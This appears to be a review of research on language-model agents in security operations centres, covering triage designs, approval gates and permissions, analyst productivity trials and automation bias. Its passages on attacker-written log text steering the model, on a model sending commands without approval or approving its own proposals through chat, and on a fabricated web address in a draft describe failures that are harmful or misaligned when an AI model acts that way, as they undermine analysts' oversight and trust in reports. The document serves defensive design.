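A single agent is the simplest design. Of the five designs that Tsegai and colleagues compared, the best made at most three searches and then gave its verdict. It caught 59.6% of the attack alerts and almost never flagged harmless activity. Two of the other designs had the model review its own verdict, which is a poor safeguard, at least with GPT-4.1. In one, the review corrected 16 wrong verdicts but turned 79 correct ones into wrong ones. In the other, it corrected 25 and turned 132 wrong.

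AIDA divides the work among three models. The first investigates and commits to a verdict, the second challenges it after seeing only the evidence, and the third decides between them or triggers more searches. On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 3.1% of the attacks and passed 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. Each alert took about 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents.

The debate between the models does not explain the drop in missed attacks. The final model overruled the investigator 31 times, each time stopping a false alarm, and never caught an attack that the investigator had dismissed. In a smaller test with 300 alerts, the investigator working alone caught 92.6% of attacks, the same share as the full system, and used less than a fifth as much text. These versions all kept the ledger and the search program, so the improvement probably came from how AIDA collects and records evidence or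 from the investigator's instructions, but the experiment cannot separate those causes.

The benchmark was also easier than its size suggests. Two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A script that escalated everything from those two rules would have caught those 220 with no false alarms, whereas AIDA caught 218 with 12 false alarms. Nobody would know in advance to write that script, and such errors often have harmless causes on a busy public website, but the result is still little evidence of how well AIDA detects subtler attacks. AIDA missed all three alerts about service scanning, though three is too few to support a conclusion. In the second scenario, however, which had more varied attacks, it caught 19 of 20 with two false alarms.

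Tsegai and colleagues present AIDA as support for analysts, but in their experiment it settled more than four-fifths of the alerts without an analyst. A SOC that ran it this way would be closing alerts automatically, however good the ledger. To keep the decision with people, the SOC would have to treat AIDA's dismissals as proposals for an analyst to accept or reject.

*CORTEX* divides the work by type of evidence instead. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025) built the system at George Mason University and Fluency Security, which sells security software. One agent manages the process, and another assigns the alert to one or more of seven workflows, which cover cases such as unusual logins or changes to credentials. Specialised agents then collect evidence and apply set criteria. For example, two logins more than 500 miles apart, with too little time to travel between them, require action. A final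 agent combines the findings, and the whole alert counts as needing action if the result of any workflow is to escalate.

Wei and colleagues tested CORTEX on investigations recorded in companies' SOCs. They scored it with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real cases a system catches with the share of its warnings that are right. For alerts that needed action, CORTEX scored 0.78 and a single agent with the same tools scored 0.66. CORTEX's reported false positive rate was 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for the single agent. CORTEX took a median of 152 seconds per alert, while the single agent took 45.

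Wei and colleagues don't report the most important figure, recall (the share of real cases caught), although they list it among their measures. Their definition of the false positive rate is also confusing, because it refers to alerts that the system wrongly labelled as needing no action, which would normally be false negatives. The results suggest that dividing the work improved overall accuracy, but they don't show how many attacks CORTEX would miss.

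Eilertsen and colleagues tested a workflow in which people fix the order of the steps in advance. A standard query first summarises the network alerts. A model then picks up to four prepared queries, may write one of its own, and chooses keywords for a search of the text logs. Code runs the queries and the keyword search, a second call to the model summarises the results, and a third returns either a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain, or a request for one more round.

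The researchers ran this 100 times with each of four models on half an hour of logs from an attack, and another 100 times on a quiet half-hour. On the attack, between 81% and 100% of verdicts were correct, depending on the model. On the quiet period, the models called the activity malicious in only 2 of 400 runs, but GPT-5-mini answered "uncertain" every time. When given only the alert and the standard summary, the same models never identified the attack. According to the study's text, all four called it benign, but its table shows that three mostly answered "uncertain", which was reasonable with so little evidence.

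Repeating one case 100 times measures consistency, not how well the workflow would handle other attacks. The researchers also invented the alert and prompted the model to look for repeated login failures, and the attack contained many of them. Another weakness of the design is that the verdict step receives only the summary, so facts the summary omits cannot affect the verdict.

### Recommendations without a language model

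Copilot Guided Response is a useful comparison because its recommendations come from random forests, an older technique that combines the votes of many decision trees. Microsoft retrains them every week on the labels and actions that customers' analysts recorded. For a new incident, the system may recommend a label (true positive, false positive or benign positive) and an action (containing an account, isolating a device or stopping a virtual machine). The analyst confirms or dismisses the recommendation. Freitas and Gharib argue that full automation is often impractical because it would need perhaps 99% confidence to avoid disabling critical systems by mistake.

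The system makes a recommendation only when its estimated accuracy is at least 90%. At that threshold, it labels 41% of incidents. Its coverage for actions averages 62%, and analysts get no recommendation for the rest.

In one region's test, the model labelled 220 of the 1,149 true positives, or 19%, as harmless. Freitas and Gharib call such mistakes rare and report a rate of 2.4%, but that is a share of all 9,160 incidents in the test, most of which were harmless. Microsoft trained and tested the model that recommends actions on alerts where an analyst had already taken an action, so its near-perfect score of 0.99 measures how often it picks the same action, not whether anyone should have acted.

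| Design | What chooses the searches | Attacks it called harmless | Harmless cases it called attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, best of five (Tsegai and colleagues) | The model | 40.4% of 225 alerts | 0.1% of 1,022 alerts |
| AIDA (Tsegai and colleagues) | The investigating model | 3.1% of 225 alerts | 1.2% of 1,022 alerts |
| CORTEX (Wei and colleagues) | Agents that follow set workflows | Not reported | 14.2%, by an unclear definition |
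| Prepared workflow (Eilertsen and colleagues) | The model, mostly from a list | 0% to 4% of runs on one attack | 0% to 1% of runs on one quiet period |
| Copilot Guided Response (Freitas and Gharib) | Nothing, since it uses existing alert data | 19% of 1,149 incidents | 1.6% of 8,011 incidents |

The designs in the table can't be ranked against each other because their data differ too much. Comparisons within each study are more reliable, and they favour systems that make the model gather evidence in a structured way. There is less evidence that adding more agents helps in itself. The choice of model also matters a great deal. On the 300-alert test, AIDA scored an F1 of 0.952 with Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, and 0.098 with Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the same size. A SOC should therefore repeat its tests whenever it changes the model, even if nothing else changes.

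### Why an instruction to ask first is not a permission

A prompt can instruct a model to request an analyst's approval before it isolates a computer. The instruction makes the model more likely to do so, but it can still send the command without approval if its account has permission.

Models also respond differently to the same instruction. Eilertsen and colleagues told all four of their models to answer "malicious" or "benign" only with high confidence. Given just the alert and the standard summary of the attack period, GPT-5-mini answered "uncertain" in all 100 runs and Google's Gemma answered "benign" in all 100. This is indirect evidence about how models would follow an instruction to ask before acting, because the instruction tested concerned verdicts. But there is little reason to expect "ask first" to work more uniformly, and a supplier's update could change how a model responds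 to it overnight.

The system that receives a command enforces permissions. If the model's account has no right to isolate computers, the EDR platform rejects the command whatever text the model produces. Suppose that a model follows the instruction "ask first" 999 times in 1,000 and has 2,000 opportunities to act each day. It would act without asking about twice a day. Without the permission, it could not act unless someone had configured the account wrongly or the platform had a flaw. The instruction is still worth including because it reduces futile attempts, and the SOC should investigate any that occur.

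Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) make a broader version of this argument in *Externalization in LLM Agents*. They review research on agents and conclude that many of the largest gains in reliability have come from changes around the model, such as standard tools, limits on execution and explicit control logic. They do not test this claim experimentally.

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, announced joint guidance on AI agents in general with the US National Security Agency and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The risks listed in the announcement include privilege escalation, where an agent gains more access than it should have, and gaps in accountability. The law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *CISA and ASD's ACSC Publish Joint Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems*, says that the agencies recommend building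 in security controls from the outset and starting with lower-risk tasks. Tech Jack Solutions' *CISA, ASD and NCSC Release Joint Agentic AI Guidance* adds that the agencies expect a human in the loop for high-impact actions. This second summary counts only three of the six agencies, so it is weak evidence of what the guidance requires.

### From a proposal to an action

To propose an action, the model fills in a form with an action from a fixed list, one exact target and reasons linked to raw records. Where possible, software should work out the expected disruption from company records, because if the model's analysis of the incident is wrong, its estimate of the consequences may be wrong too.

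A policy service, a separate program with no language model in it, checks the form. It looks up whether the organisation allows this action on this kind of system, whether the analyst on duty may approve it, and how many similar actions the SOC has already taken that hour. It then rejects the proposal, passes it to the analyst or sends it to someone more senior. Its settings encode the incident policy's existing rules on who may disconnect which equipment.

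An approved proposal then goes to the approval gate, a screen that shows the action, its target, the evidence and its gaps, the expected disruption, and how to undo the action. The wording must be exact because an analyst can judge "isolate laptop FIN-0427" but not "contain the threat", which could cover almost anything. The gate should also let the analyst choose a different action or ask for another search.

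The analyst's approval covers only what the screen showed. The gate stores the action, target and settings with a single-use approval, and the execution service compares them with the command it is about to send. If the target has changed from one laptop to a whole department, the comparison fails and she receives a new request.

The approval also expires, because circumstances change. A server that was idle at 02:20 may be running the payroll at 06:00. Expiry matters when the target is offline, since some tools hold a command until the machine reconnects, which could be days later. The execution service should cancel a waiting command when its approval expires and alert the analyst that the command did not run.

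Analysts must approve the model's proposals through a channel that the model cannot use. If the SOC accepts approvals as chat messages and the model can post in that chat under an analyst's name, it can approve its own proposals. The approval gate should require the analyst's own login.

The execution service has its own account, which can perform only the listed actions. Before it acts, it checks that the target still matches what the analyst saw and saves the current settings in case the action has to be rolled back. Afterwards it checks the affected system to confirm the result, because a command that the EDR platform has accepted may still fail on the laptop.

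Rollback means different things for different actions. An administrator can restore a deleted mailbox rule from a saved copy and reconnect an isolated laptop. A revoked session can't be restored, but the employee can sign in again. Undoing a containment step needs its own approval because, for example, the attacker's software may still be on an isolated laptop. The SOC should practise rollback beforehand, since an untested procedure may fail during an incident.

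The system logs every step in an audit record that the model's account cannot edit. For queries, De La Cruz and colleagues want the record to contain the original request, the documents retrieved, the generated query, the broker's decision, the execution details and the analyst's conclusion. They explain that managers can then tell whether the model planned badly, a control failed or the system did not fit the way analysts work. For response actions, the record should also preserve what the approval screen displayed. Otherwise an investigator can establish that an analyst clicked "approve" but not what she knew at the time. How long an organisation must keep these records depends partly on the law, which a later section covers.

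De La Cruz and colleagues leave response actions out of their framework. They say that isolating devices and disabling accounts require separate governance because the consequences are greater. The acting side described here extends their broker to those actions and needs testing before a SOC relies on it.

### Evidence that an attacker wrote

Attackers write some of the text a SOC model reads, and that text can sway the model's output. De La Cruz and colleagues give command lines, web addresses, file names and email subjects as examples, and say the system should treat them as evidence, never as instructions. Wei and colleagues and Eilertsen and colleagues both name this problem as a limitation of their systems. None of the triage results above comes from a test in which someone tried to mislead the model.

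The system can label each piece of evidence by who could have written it. In a mailbox log, the mail service records when someone created a rule, but whoever created the rule chose its name, so a report should not treat the name as proof of the rule's purpose. Nor should it treat a script as routine maintenance just because the script's comments describe it that way. The IT department's list of planned changes is a better source, provided that ordinary user accounts cannot edit it.

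Labels help the analyst more than they protect the model, which may still be influenced by text marked as untrusted. The analyst therefore needs to see the raw record, in plain text with inactive links, beside the model's interpretation. The SOC can also have ordinary code run a few basic searches for every alert and put the results straight into the report. In the 02:10 incident, the analyst would then see new mailbox rules even if the model had not searched for them.

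Keeping authority outside the model limits the damage when these measures fail. A misled model can write a false report or propose the wrong action, but it can't disable an account or close an alert. The analyst can still believe a false report, so an approval gate is only as reliable as the analyst's checks.

### The 02:10 incident in this system

The three alerts about the employee reach the system within a minute of each other, and software groups them because they involve the same person. The model searches the sign-in, mailbox and EDR logs, then the travel and IT records. At 02:13 the night-shift analyst receives a report of its findings, each linked to its raw record.

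| Finding | Record | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone signed in from a country that the account had not used before, and passed the second login check | Sign-in log | The login service wrote it, but it does not show who was at the keyboard |
| The same session created a rule that forwards mail to an outside address | Mailbox log | The mail service recorded the time and session, while the user chose the rule's name |
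| The laptop is on the employee's home network and ran a script new to the EDR tool | EDR record | The tool recorded the event, but the script's own comments prove nothing |
| The company has no travel booking for her | Travel system | It may lack trips that she booked herself |

Below the table is the list that software compiled from the search ledger:

- The search for the program that started the script returned nothing.
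- The search of the IT department's planned changes failed twice, so nobody has ruled out maintenance.
- The model did not check whether other employees' mailboxes forward to the same address.

The model proposes revoking all sessions on the employee's account. The policy service finds that a night-shift analyst may approve this for ordinary staff, and the gate displays the request. The employee will have to sign in again on every device, and no scheduled payment job uses her account. The approval will expire at 02:28.

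The analyst opens the sign-in and mailbox records, then phones the employee, who is at home. She says she did not create the rule, but she did accept a login prompt on her phone a few minutes earlier because she assumed it was a fault. The analyst adds this explanation, which no log could have supplied, to the case and approves the request at 02:19. The execution service revokes the sessions and confirms in the login service that none remain open.

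That approval does not extend to anything else. Because the attacker probably has the password, the analyst requests a password reset through the same gate. She also approves isolating the laptop, since the script is still unexplained, and deleting the forwarding rule after the service has saved a copy as evidence. The model then searches the other mailboxes, finds a manager's account that forwards to the same address, and proposes revoking that account's sessions too. That manager approves large payments overnight, so the policy service sends the request to the duty manager, who has the authority to interrupt those payments. The account stays connected until the duty manager has read the evidence.

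## Do analysts work faster and better with an LLM?

Analysts seem to finish routine alerts sooner when a model collects the evidence, perhaps in about a third less time, although most of the timings behind that figure are weak evidence. There is less evidence that they also make better decisions, and almost none that SOC analysts miss fewer attacks. Most studies each took place at a single organisation, and the people who ran them often built or sold the tool.

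### What analysts ask a chatbot

The longest record of analysts using an LLM in a working SOC runs from May 2023 to March 2024, so it is already dated. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analyses 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 during that period. The analysts worked at eSentire, which monitors other firms' systems for attacks. eSentire and CSIRO funded the study.

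The analysts used GPT-4 by pasting text into a browser. The model could not search the SOC's logs or the internet, and company policy barred analysts from giving it confidential data. About 31% of the queries concerned commands, typically ones that analysts had found in logs and wanted explained. Another 22% were requests for help with writing, such as describing an incident more clearly, and 11% concerned code, scripts or search patterns. A few of the longer conversations seem to have been about CVs and performance reviews.

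Most exchanges were short. Many consisted of a single query, and three-quarters of the 532 longer conversations had only two or three queries. Analysts often asked what one command did and then asked about the next, or requested a rewrite and then a shorter version.

Only about 4% of queries asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts prefer evidence and want to make the decision themselves. Analysts may also have asked for few verdicts because GPT-4 was a poor source of them, since it could not see who the user was or what else had happened on the machine. The researchers systematically classified the questions but not the answers, though they note that when analysts asked about a command, GPT-4 often pointed out suspicious behaviour and recommended next steps. Analysts may therefore have received judgements much more often than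 they requested them.

Use was uneven across analysts. One sent about 600 queries, nearly a fifth of the total, while 34 of the 45 used the model little. Thirteen stopped within two months, including one who had just received two wrong answers in a row and one whose request the model had refused. Overall use still grew, from fewer than 10 queries a day in the first summer to more than 30 in early 2024.

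The study did not measure how quickly analysts worked or check whether GPT-4's answers were right. It shows what analysts who chose to take part asked a chatbot that had access only to what they pasted in.

*Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 892 Reddit posts about LLMs in security work, written between December 2022 and September 2025. Posters most often discussed using LLMs for triage and incident response, but those who described tools they had adopted tended to use them for lower-risk tasks whose results they could easily check. Many reported working more efficiently, but posters also complained about unreliable output and the time it took to verify it. The researchers could not confirm that the posters worked in security, and they suspect that Reddit users are more interested in new technology than practitioners in general.

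### A companion that gathers the evidence

An LLM changes analysts' work much more when it can search the logs. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, the "SOC AI Companion", developed during 14 months in the SOC of a large university. Two doctoral students took jobs there as tier 1 analysts, learned the routine and built the tool around it.

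An analyst gives the companion a ticket number. The model reads the alert, looks up the outside address in services that track malicious sites, and searches the SIEM for the internal machine that contacted it. It then finds the machine's owner in the university's device records and drafts a report with a verdict, a recommendation and the supporting evidence. Previously, analysts did this by copying values between browser tabs.

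The companion can call only a fixed set of read-only functions, so it cannot close a ticket or disable an account. It runs on a computer inside the SOC, which keeps internal data on the university's network, and mostly uses GLM-4.7-Flash, a fairly small open model. Analysts can write their own system prompts, standing instructions that tell the model which searches to run first, when to drop a line of inquiry and how to lay out the report.

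Experienced analysts gained access to the companion in late April 2026 and chose which tickets to use it on. The researchers compared the companion's draft with the report the analyst filed for 108 tickets up to the end of July. Three of the six analysts in the data handled 100 of the tickets.

The first version presented search results as text, and analysts used it on only three tickets in more than four weeks. One insisted on repeating the searches by hand. On 28 May the researchers added screenshots of the web pages behind each lookup. Separate software takes the screenshots, so the model, which produces only text, cannot invent them. Analysts became much more willing to use the tool, and over the last four weeks of measurement they ran 48% of the SOC's tickets through it. By then they also had more practice, and the researchers had revised the default prompt, so the screenshots may not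 account for all of the increase.

Analysts reused some or all of the draft's text in their reports on 98 of the 108 tickets (91%). They agreed with the companion's verdict on 67% of tickets and kept its recommendation on 69%. On 34 tickets, they deleted the recommended action and filed the report without one.

Many of these differences came from local knowledge. The companion labelled 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as benign. Fifteen of the 26 involved a connection through a Cloudflare tunnel, which can make a private computer reachable from the internet. Attackers use such tunnels, but so do students with hobby projects. The analysts knew how common the student use was at their university, and none of the companion's tools could have provided that information.

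On seven tickets, the companion's verdict was malicious and the analyst's was benign. Banstola and colleagues consider one of these a clear error by the model. The alert had mentioned malware as background, and the draft described it as if it were on the machine. The other six could have been judged either way. In another case, the companion named a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. The analyst discovered this only by asking where the address had come from.

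### Why reuse is not accuracy

The high rate of reuse shows that analysts found the drafts useful, but not that the drafts were correct. The researchers' similarity score compares the words in the draft with those in the final report. Even a report that an analyst wrote from scratch scores about 50%, because it mentions the same machines and addresses. Drafts made with an analyst's own prompt had a median score of 98%, compared with 70% for the default prompt. Banstola and colleagues argue that analysts trust the companion more as they shape its behaviour. But keen users are also more likely to write a prompt, and a draft in their preferred format needs less editing whether or not its verdict is correct.

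The analysts had also read the draft before they decided, so their agreement with it is not an independent check. This matters most for alerts that the companion labelled benign. The published counts imply that analysts closed all 38 as benign. They may all have been harmless, but if one was an attack, the study would have counted the shared mistake as agreement.

Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that the analysts were not independent judges of accuracy, and suggest hiring others to redo some of the tickets. They cite the changed verdicts and the fabricated address as signs that analysts stayed alert. But in nearly all the changes, analysts lowered the severity of a verdict or removed an action, and they raised a verdict only twice. This fits a queue of mostly harmless alerts, and it means the study provides little evidence of how well analysts notice an attack that the companion has missed.

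### How much time analysts save

Banstola and colleagues estimate that the companion saved its three heaviest users 30% to 50% of their time per ticket. They based the estimate on measured times and on interviews with the analysts before and after they used the companion.

| Analyst | Tickets | Median time with the companion | Earlier estimate of the time by hand | Later estimate of the saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
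| A2 | 42 | 9.9 minutes | 10 to 20 minutes | Half |
| A3 | 39 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, up to an hour if unfamiliar | About 40% |
| A5 | 19 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes if routine, 20 to 30 if complex | 10 minutes a ticket |

A3's figures are consistent with a time saving of about half, and A2's with anything from almost none to half. If A5 used the companion mainly for complex tickets, the companion may have saved up to a third of the time, but if the tickets were routine, they took more than twice as long as A5 estimated they would take by hand.

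The SOC had no record of when analysts started work on a ticket without the companion, so the "by hand" times are guesses. People are often poor at estimating how long routine work takes, and these three analysts had chosen to use the tool heavily. They also chose the tickets, and may have picked ones that suited it. However, the times for assisted tickets include periods when the analyst was dealing with other alerts or had gone home, which makes the tool look slower. The estimate is plausible, but it could be much too high or too low.

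*Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* (Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, February 2026) reports an earlier test that timed the work directly. The two students who built the companion processed eight real tickets twice, once by hand and once with its help, alternating which came first. The paper reports a time saving of about 40%, but the times in its table give 36%.

The order of the attempts made a large difference. When the manual attempt came first, the assisted attempt took 56% less time. When the assisted attempt came first, it took only 4% less time than the manual one, because the student already knew the case by the time they worked it by hand. Comparing only first attempts avoids this problem. These averaged 15.9 minutes by hand and 10.0 with the companion, a saving of 37%, but the two averages come from different sets of four tickets, and the people who timed the attempts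 had built the tool.

A new tool can also slow analysts down at first. In *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026) describe six months in which two doctoral students developed LLM tools with the SOC of a multinational company. Their first tool for writing log queries could not read details from the alert, so it filled in generic or invented values, and analysts complained that it disrupted their work. The students added a separate box for log data and collected example queries from the analysts, who then used the tool more often. The evidence comes from field notes, interviews and observation, so it is better suited to explaining adoption than to measuring time saved.

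*Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024), a larger-scale Microsoft study, looks at Security Copilot in live operations and at how long organisations take to resolve an incident. Security Copilot summarises incidents, explains malicious scripts and turns plain-language requests into log queries. It is a different system from Copilot Guided Response.

Managers care about time to resolution, and live data avoids the artificiality of a laboratory. But a shorter time can mean that analysts found the answer sooner or that they checked less before closing the incident. Organisations may also make other changes when they adopt a new tool, such as hiring staff or adjusting detection rules, and a study has to separate the effects of those changes from the effect of the tool.

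### A randomised trial from Microsoft

A randomised controlled trial deals with that last problem by assigning the tool at random, so that the groups otherwise differ only by chance. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested an agent that triages emails employees have reported as possible phishing. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent, and calls the trial the first of its kind.

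Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many true positives per minute as the control group. The agent also sorts the queue, which can raise this rate a lot even if analysts judge each email no faster. Suppose that 10 of 100 reported emails are malicious and each email takes a minute to judge. An analyst who reads them in random order finds one malicious email in the first ten minutes, on average. With a perfect ranking, she finds all ten in that time. She finds the same ten in either order if she works through the whole queue.

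The ranking therefore helps most when a team can't finish its queue, or when a malicious email does more harm the longer it waits. Bono found that both the ranking and the agent's explanations of its verdicts contributed substantially to the gain. Because the reported figure is "up to" 6.5, it is the best result and not the typical one.

The trial reports a 77% improvement in the accuracy of analysts' verdicts. If accuracy means the share of verdicts that were correct, the control group was right at most 56% of the time, because a 77% improvement on anything higher would exceed 100%. That is low for trained analysts judging emails, so the sample may have been difficult or the trial may have defined accuracy in another way. The result is the best evidence so far that an LLM agent can improve both analysts' decisions and their speed, but it covers only one task and is worth repeating with an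 independent team.

### Do people catch more attacks with help?

In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), all at CSIRO, measured missed attacks directly, but in people who were not security analysts. They asked 34 people to classify emails as phishing or legitimate, and 24 people to classify network traffic records as normal or an intrusion. Participants did half the task alone and half with an LLM they could question. The intrusion group had studied computer science but had never done this kind of work.

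| Task and condition | Attacks caught | Warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing, people alone | 91% | 73% |
| Phishing, people with Llama 2 | 94% | 77% |
| Phishing, Llama 2 alone | 100% | 60% |
| Intrusions, people alone | 59% | 73% |
| Intrusions, people with GPT-4 | 75% | 78% |
| Intrusions, GPT-4 alone | 50% | 100% |

GPT-4's help made little difference to phishing, where people already did well. For intrusions, the share that participants missed fell from 41% to 25%, and participants working with GPT-4 caught more than either did alone. In the intrusion task, participants replaced a wrong answer with GPT-4's correct one in 14 cases and gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in five.

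These results come from few examples. Each participant in the intrusion task judged only four traffic records, first two alone and then two others with GPT-4. The researchers used this order for everyone to avoid tiring them, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The second pair of records may also have been easier. The phishing task used both orders, which makes its smaller gain more credible, although each participant saw only six emails.

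Half of the traffic records were intrusions, a far higher share than in a real alert queue. Tariq and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to treat every event as potentially malicious unless the evidence convincingly showed otherwise, which could cause many false alarms where attacks are rare. Both models are also old, so the size of the effect may differ for current ones.

In another experiment, on incident reports, Kramer and colleagues tested LLM summaries with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. According to a review by Hahn and colleagues, summaries that the model wrote by itself frequently omitted critical details or introduced errors. When analysts worked with the model, the summaries could become more readable and consistent, and took less effort. More readable summaries are useful to a team that hands incidents from one shift to the next, but they may still be incomplete.

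Exercises on simulated networks have produced claims of improvement but little evidence that a SOC could rely on. Mohsin and colleagues, who ran the CyberAlly exercises described earlier, say that a ChatGPT-based assistant reduced analysts' workload and improved coordination in a simulated SOC. They trained the assistant themselves on material from wargames. Researchers running a simulation know exactly which attacks took place, so they could count the ones that analysts miss. However, analysts in an exercise expect an attack and are likely to be more watchful than on an ordinary night shift.

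| Study | Who ran or funded it | Who used the model | Speed | Quality of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | CSIRO and eSentire | 45 analysts, by choice | Not measured | Not measured |
| Banstola and colleagues, 108 tickets | US National Science Foundation and Office of Naval Research | Six analysts, by choice | 30% to 50% less time, partly from users' estimates | No independent check |
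| Banstola and colleagues, eight tickets | The same two US funders | The two students who built the tool | 36% less time | Individual examples only |
| Bono | Microsoft | Analysts in a randomised trial | Up to 6.5 times as many true positives per minute | 77% better verdict accuracy |
| Tariq and colleagues | CSIRO researchers | People who were not analysts | Not measured | Missed intrusions fell from 41% to 25% |

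### Who gains most

The time saved seems to depend heavily on the type of work. In the eight-ticket test, the companion saved the most time on tickets whose evidence was spread over many tools. It saved none on a ticket that required decoding the contents of network traffic, because the student had to do that part by hand either way. A SOC whose tools already share data would probably save less than the university did.

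Inexperienced people may benefit more than experts. Tariq and colleagues found the larger gain in the less familiar task, where 40% of participants said they had learned a lot, compared with 15% in the phishing task. However, none of the participants was an analyst. At the university, managers gave the companion only to analysts with at least six months' experience, because newcomers might overlook its errors. At eSentire, more than half of the participants were tier 1 analysts, but the researchers did not link individual queries to job roles. None of these studies therefore shows what happens when a newly hired tier 1 analyst uses a model on real alerts.

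Results also depend on the analyst's interest in the tool. At eSentire, 11 of the 45 analysts accounted for most of the growth in use, and at the university three people did nearly all the work with the companion. Results from such volunteers probably overstate what a SOC would gain by requiring everyone to use the same tool. But some of the analysts who gave up early might have stayed with a better model or a tool that could search the logs.

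The benefit of saving time also depends on how the time is used. A2 said that the companion took over boring procedural work and left more time to look into each ticket. That extra time might improve decisions. If a manager instead gave each analyst more tickets or ran a smaller shift, decisions might not improve, even though the minutes saved per ticket would be the same.

### The attacks nobody counted

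Missed attacks are the most serious errors in triage, and the ones these studies provide the least evidence about. This is partly because researchers can't count missed attacks without knowing which closed alerts were real, and a SOC closes an alert because it believes the alert is harmless. Field studies therefore tend to compare the model's verdict with the analyst's, which doesn't detect attacks that both miss.

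Independent reviewers could recheck closed tickets, but they would need many of them. If they rechecked the 38 alerts that both the companion and the analysts considered benign and found no attacks, the true error rate on such alerts could still be as high as about 8%, at 95% confidence. Even that figure assumes the 38 alerts were a random sample, which they were not.

Researchers have also published little on whether LLM help leads to faster containment or fewer needless lockouts. These outcomes reflect a SOC's purpose more closely than ticket times do. The long-term effects on skill are equally unclear. Analysts may learn from reading good explanations every day, but they may also forget how to run their own searches if they stop doing so.

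A wrong decision can even shorten the time to resolution. In the 02:10 incident, the analyst read the records, phoned the employee and revoked the employee's sessions at 02:19, with more work still to do. Another analyst might have accepted a draft that explained the sign-in as business travel and closed the ticket at 02:14. His time to resolution would have been much shorter, but the attacker would still have been reading the employee's mail.

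## Do the people who review the model's output really check it?

Automation bias leads to errors of commission, where a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, where a person misses something the machine did not flag. Suppose the finance employee in the 02:10 incident really is travelling, and the model still recommends cutting off her account. An analyst who approves this without opening the travel record makes an error of commission. An analyst makes an error of omission if the model's report leaves out the forwarding rule and the analyst misses the rule by never opening the mailbox log.

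These errors do not correspond neatly to false positives and false negatives. An analyst who accepts a draft that calls a real attack harmless makes an error of commission by following wrong advice, but the result is a false negative, because the attack is missed.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risks, describes both errors among users of older automation in settings such as aviation. It also cites evidence of automation bias in decisions people make with AI, including medical diagnoses, and says the size of the effect seems to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable. People can also make the opposite mistake and ignore correct output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on how far language models rely on security scanners, summarises the research on people and lists false alarms as a common cause of this.

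### What SOC staff worry about

Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Seven were analysts, nine were security engineers, three attacked their own organisations' systems to find weaknesses, and six were managers. All 25 had used LLMs. Most of the researchers work at German universities and research institutes, and a German ministry and the company nicos AG funded the lead researcher.

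Each participant listed possible uses of LLMs, sketched a workflow and then argued against it. They also rated five risks: invented information, bias, declining performance, data leaks and over-reliance. Over-reliance was rated highest in almost all interviews, mainly because it could let an attack through. One security chief said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." The ghosts were false positives, the main complaint in much of the earlier research on SOCs.

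The practitioners described this change in retrospect, since the researchers did not interview them before they began using LLMs. The researchers themselves also included over-reliance in the list and defined it as a danger, but participants had raised concerns of their own before they saw the list.

Most participants said people were more to blame for over-reliance than the technology was. The causes they named included inexperience, time pressure, exhaustion, persuasive explanations and a weaker sense of responsibility when a machine contributes to the decision. One SOC manager predicted that people who find a model useful at home might start using it at work, skip one review because that is easier, then skip another, until the model is making more and more of the decisions without anyone noticing. A few participants admitted that they did not always verify a model's output. The true number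 may be higher, because people tend to overstate how carefully they work.

Most participants wanted people to verify the output before it took effect, and some described this as their normal practice. At one SOC, experienced colleagues cross-check it by hand. Most other safeguards were still only plans. Almost all participants recommended letting the model look up the organisation's own records, but only one reported having set this up. Many wanted the model to give reasons and sources, while others warned that its sources are not always reliable and that it can produce convincing arguments for wrong answers.

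A majority also wanted models to lean towards false positives and leave the final check to people. This makes sense if a missed attack does far more harm than a wasted investigation, but it adds harmless alerts to the queue. Some participants thought only experts could reliably spot a model's mistakes. If so, the tools are riskiest for junior analysts, the group that other participants expected to benefit most.

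The study is good evidence of what experienced users fear, but it does not measure how often anyone approved a wrong output. The participants were volunteers, mostly from Western Europe, and probably more interested in LLMs than the average analyst.

### What experiments on reviewers found

Researchers have measured over-reliance more directly in other kinds of work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 crowdworkers to check greenhouse gas figures. The crowdworkers were told that an AI had read the figures from company reports, but the researchers had chosen them to control the errors. Each participant checked ten figures, and the analysis covers the last seven, of which four were wrong.

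Some participants, chosen at random, had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, while the rest only had to mark it as wrong. Those who had to enter a value rejected fewer figures and accepted more of the wrong ones, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites as an example of people taking mental shortcuts. But the extra work also made them less likely to reject correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not fall (68%, compared with 66% for the others).

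A missed attack usually does far more harm than a needless check, so accepting a proposed closure in a SOC should take about as much effort as rejecting it.

Participants caught 82% of the wrong figures that contained a typing mistake, but only 31% of those that broke the rules for what counted as an emission. Similarly, an analyst might notice a wrong computer name in a report but miss that a travel booking doesn't explain a new forwarding rule. Participants also spent about as long on wrong figures as on correct ones, averaging 54 and 55 seconds respectively, so a SOC can't assume that an analyst who kept a report open for a minute has checked it properly.

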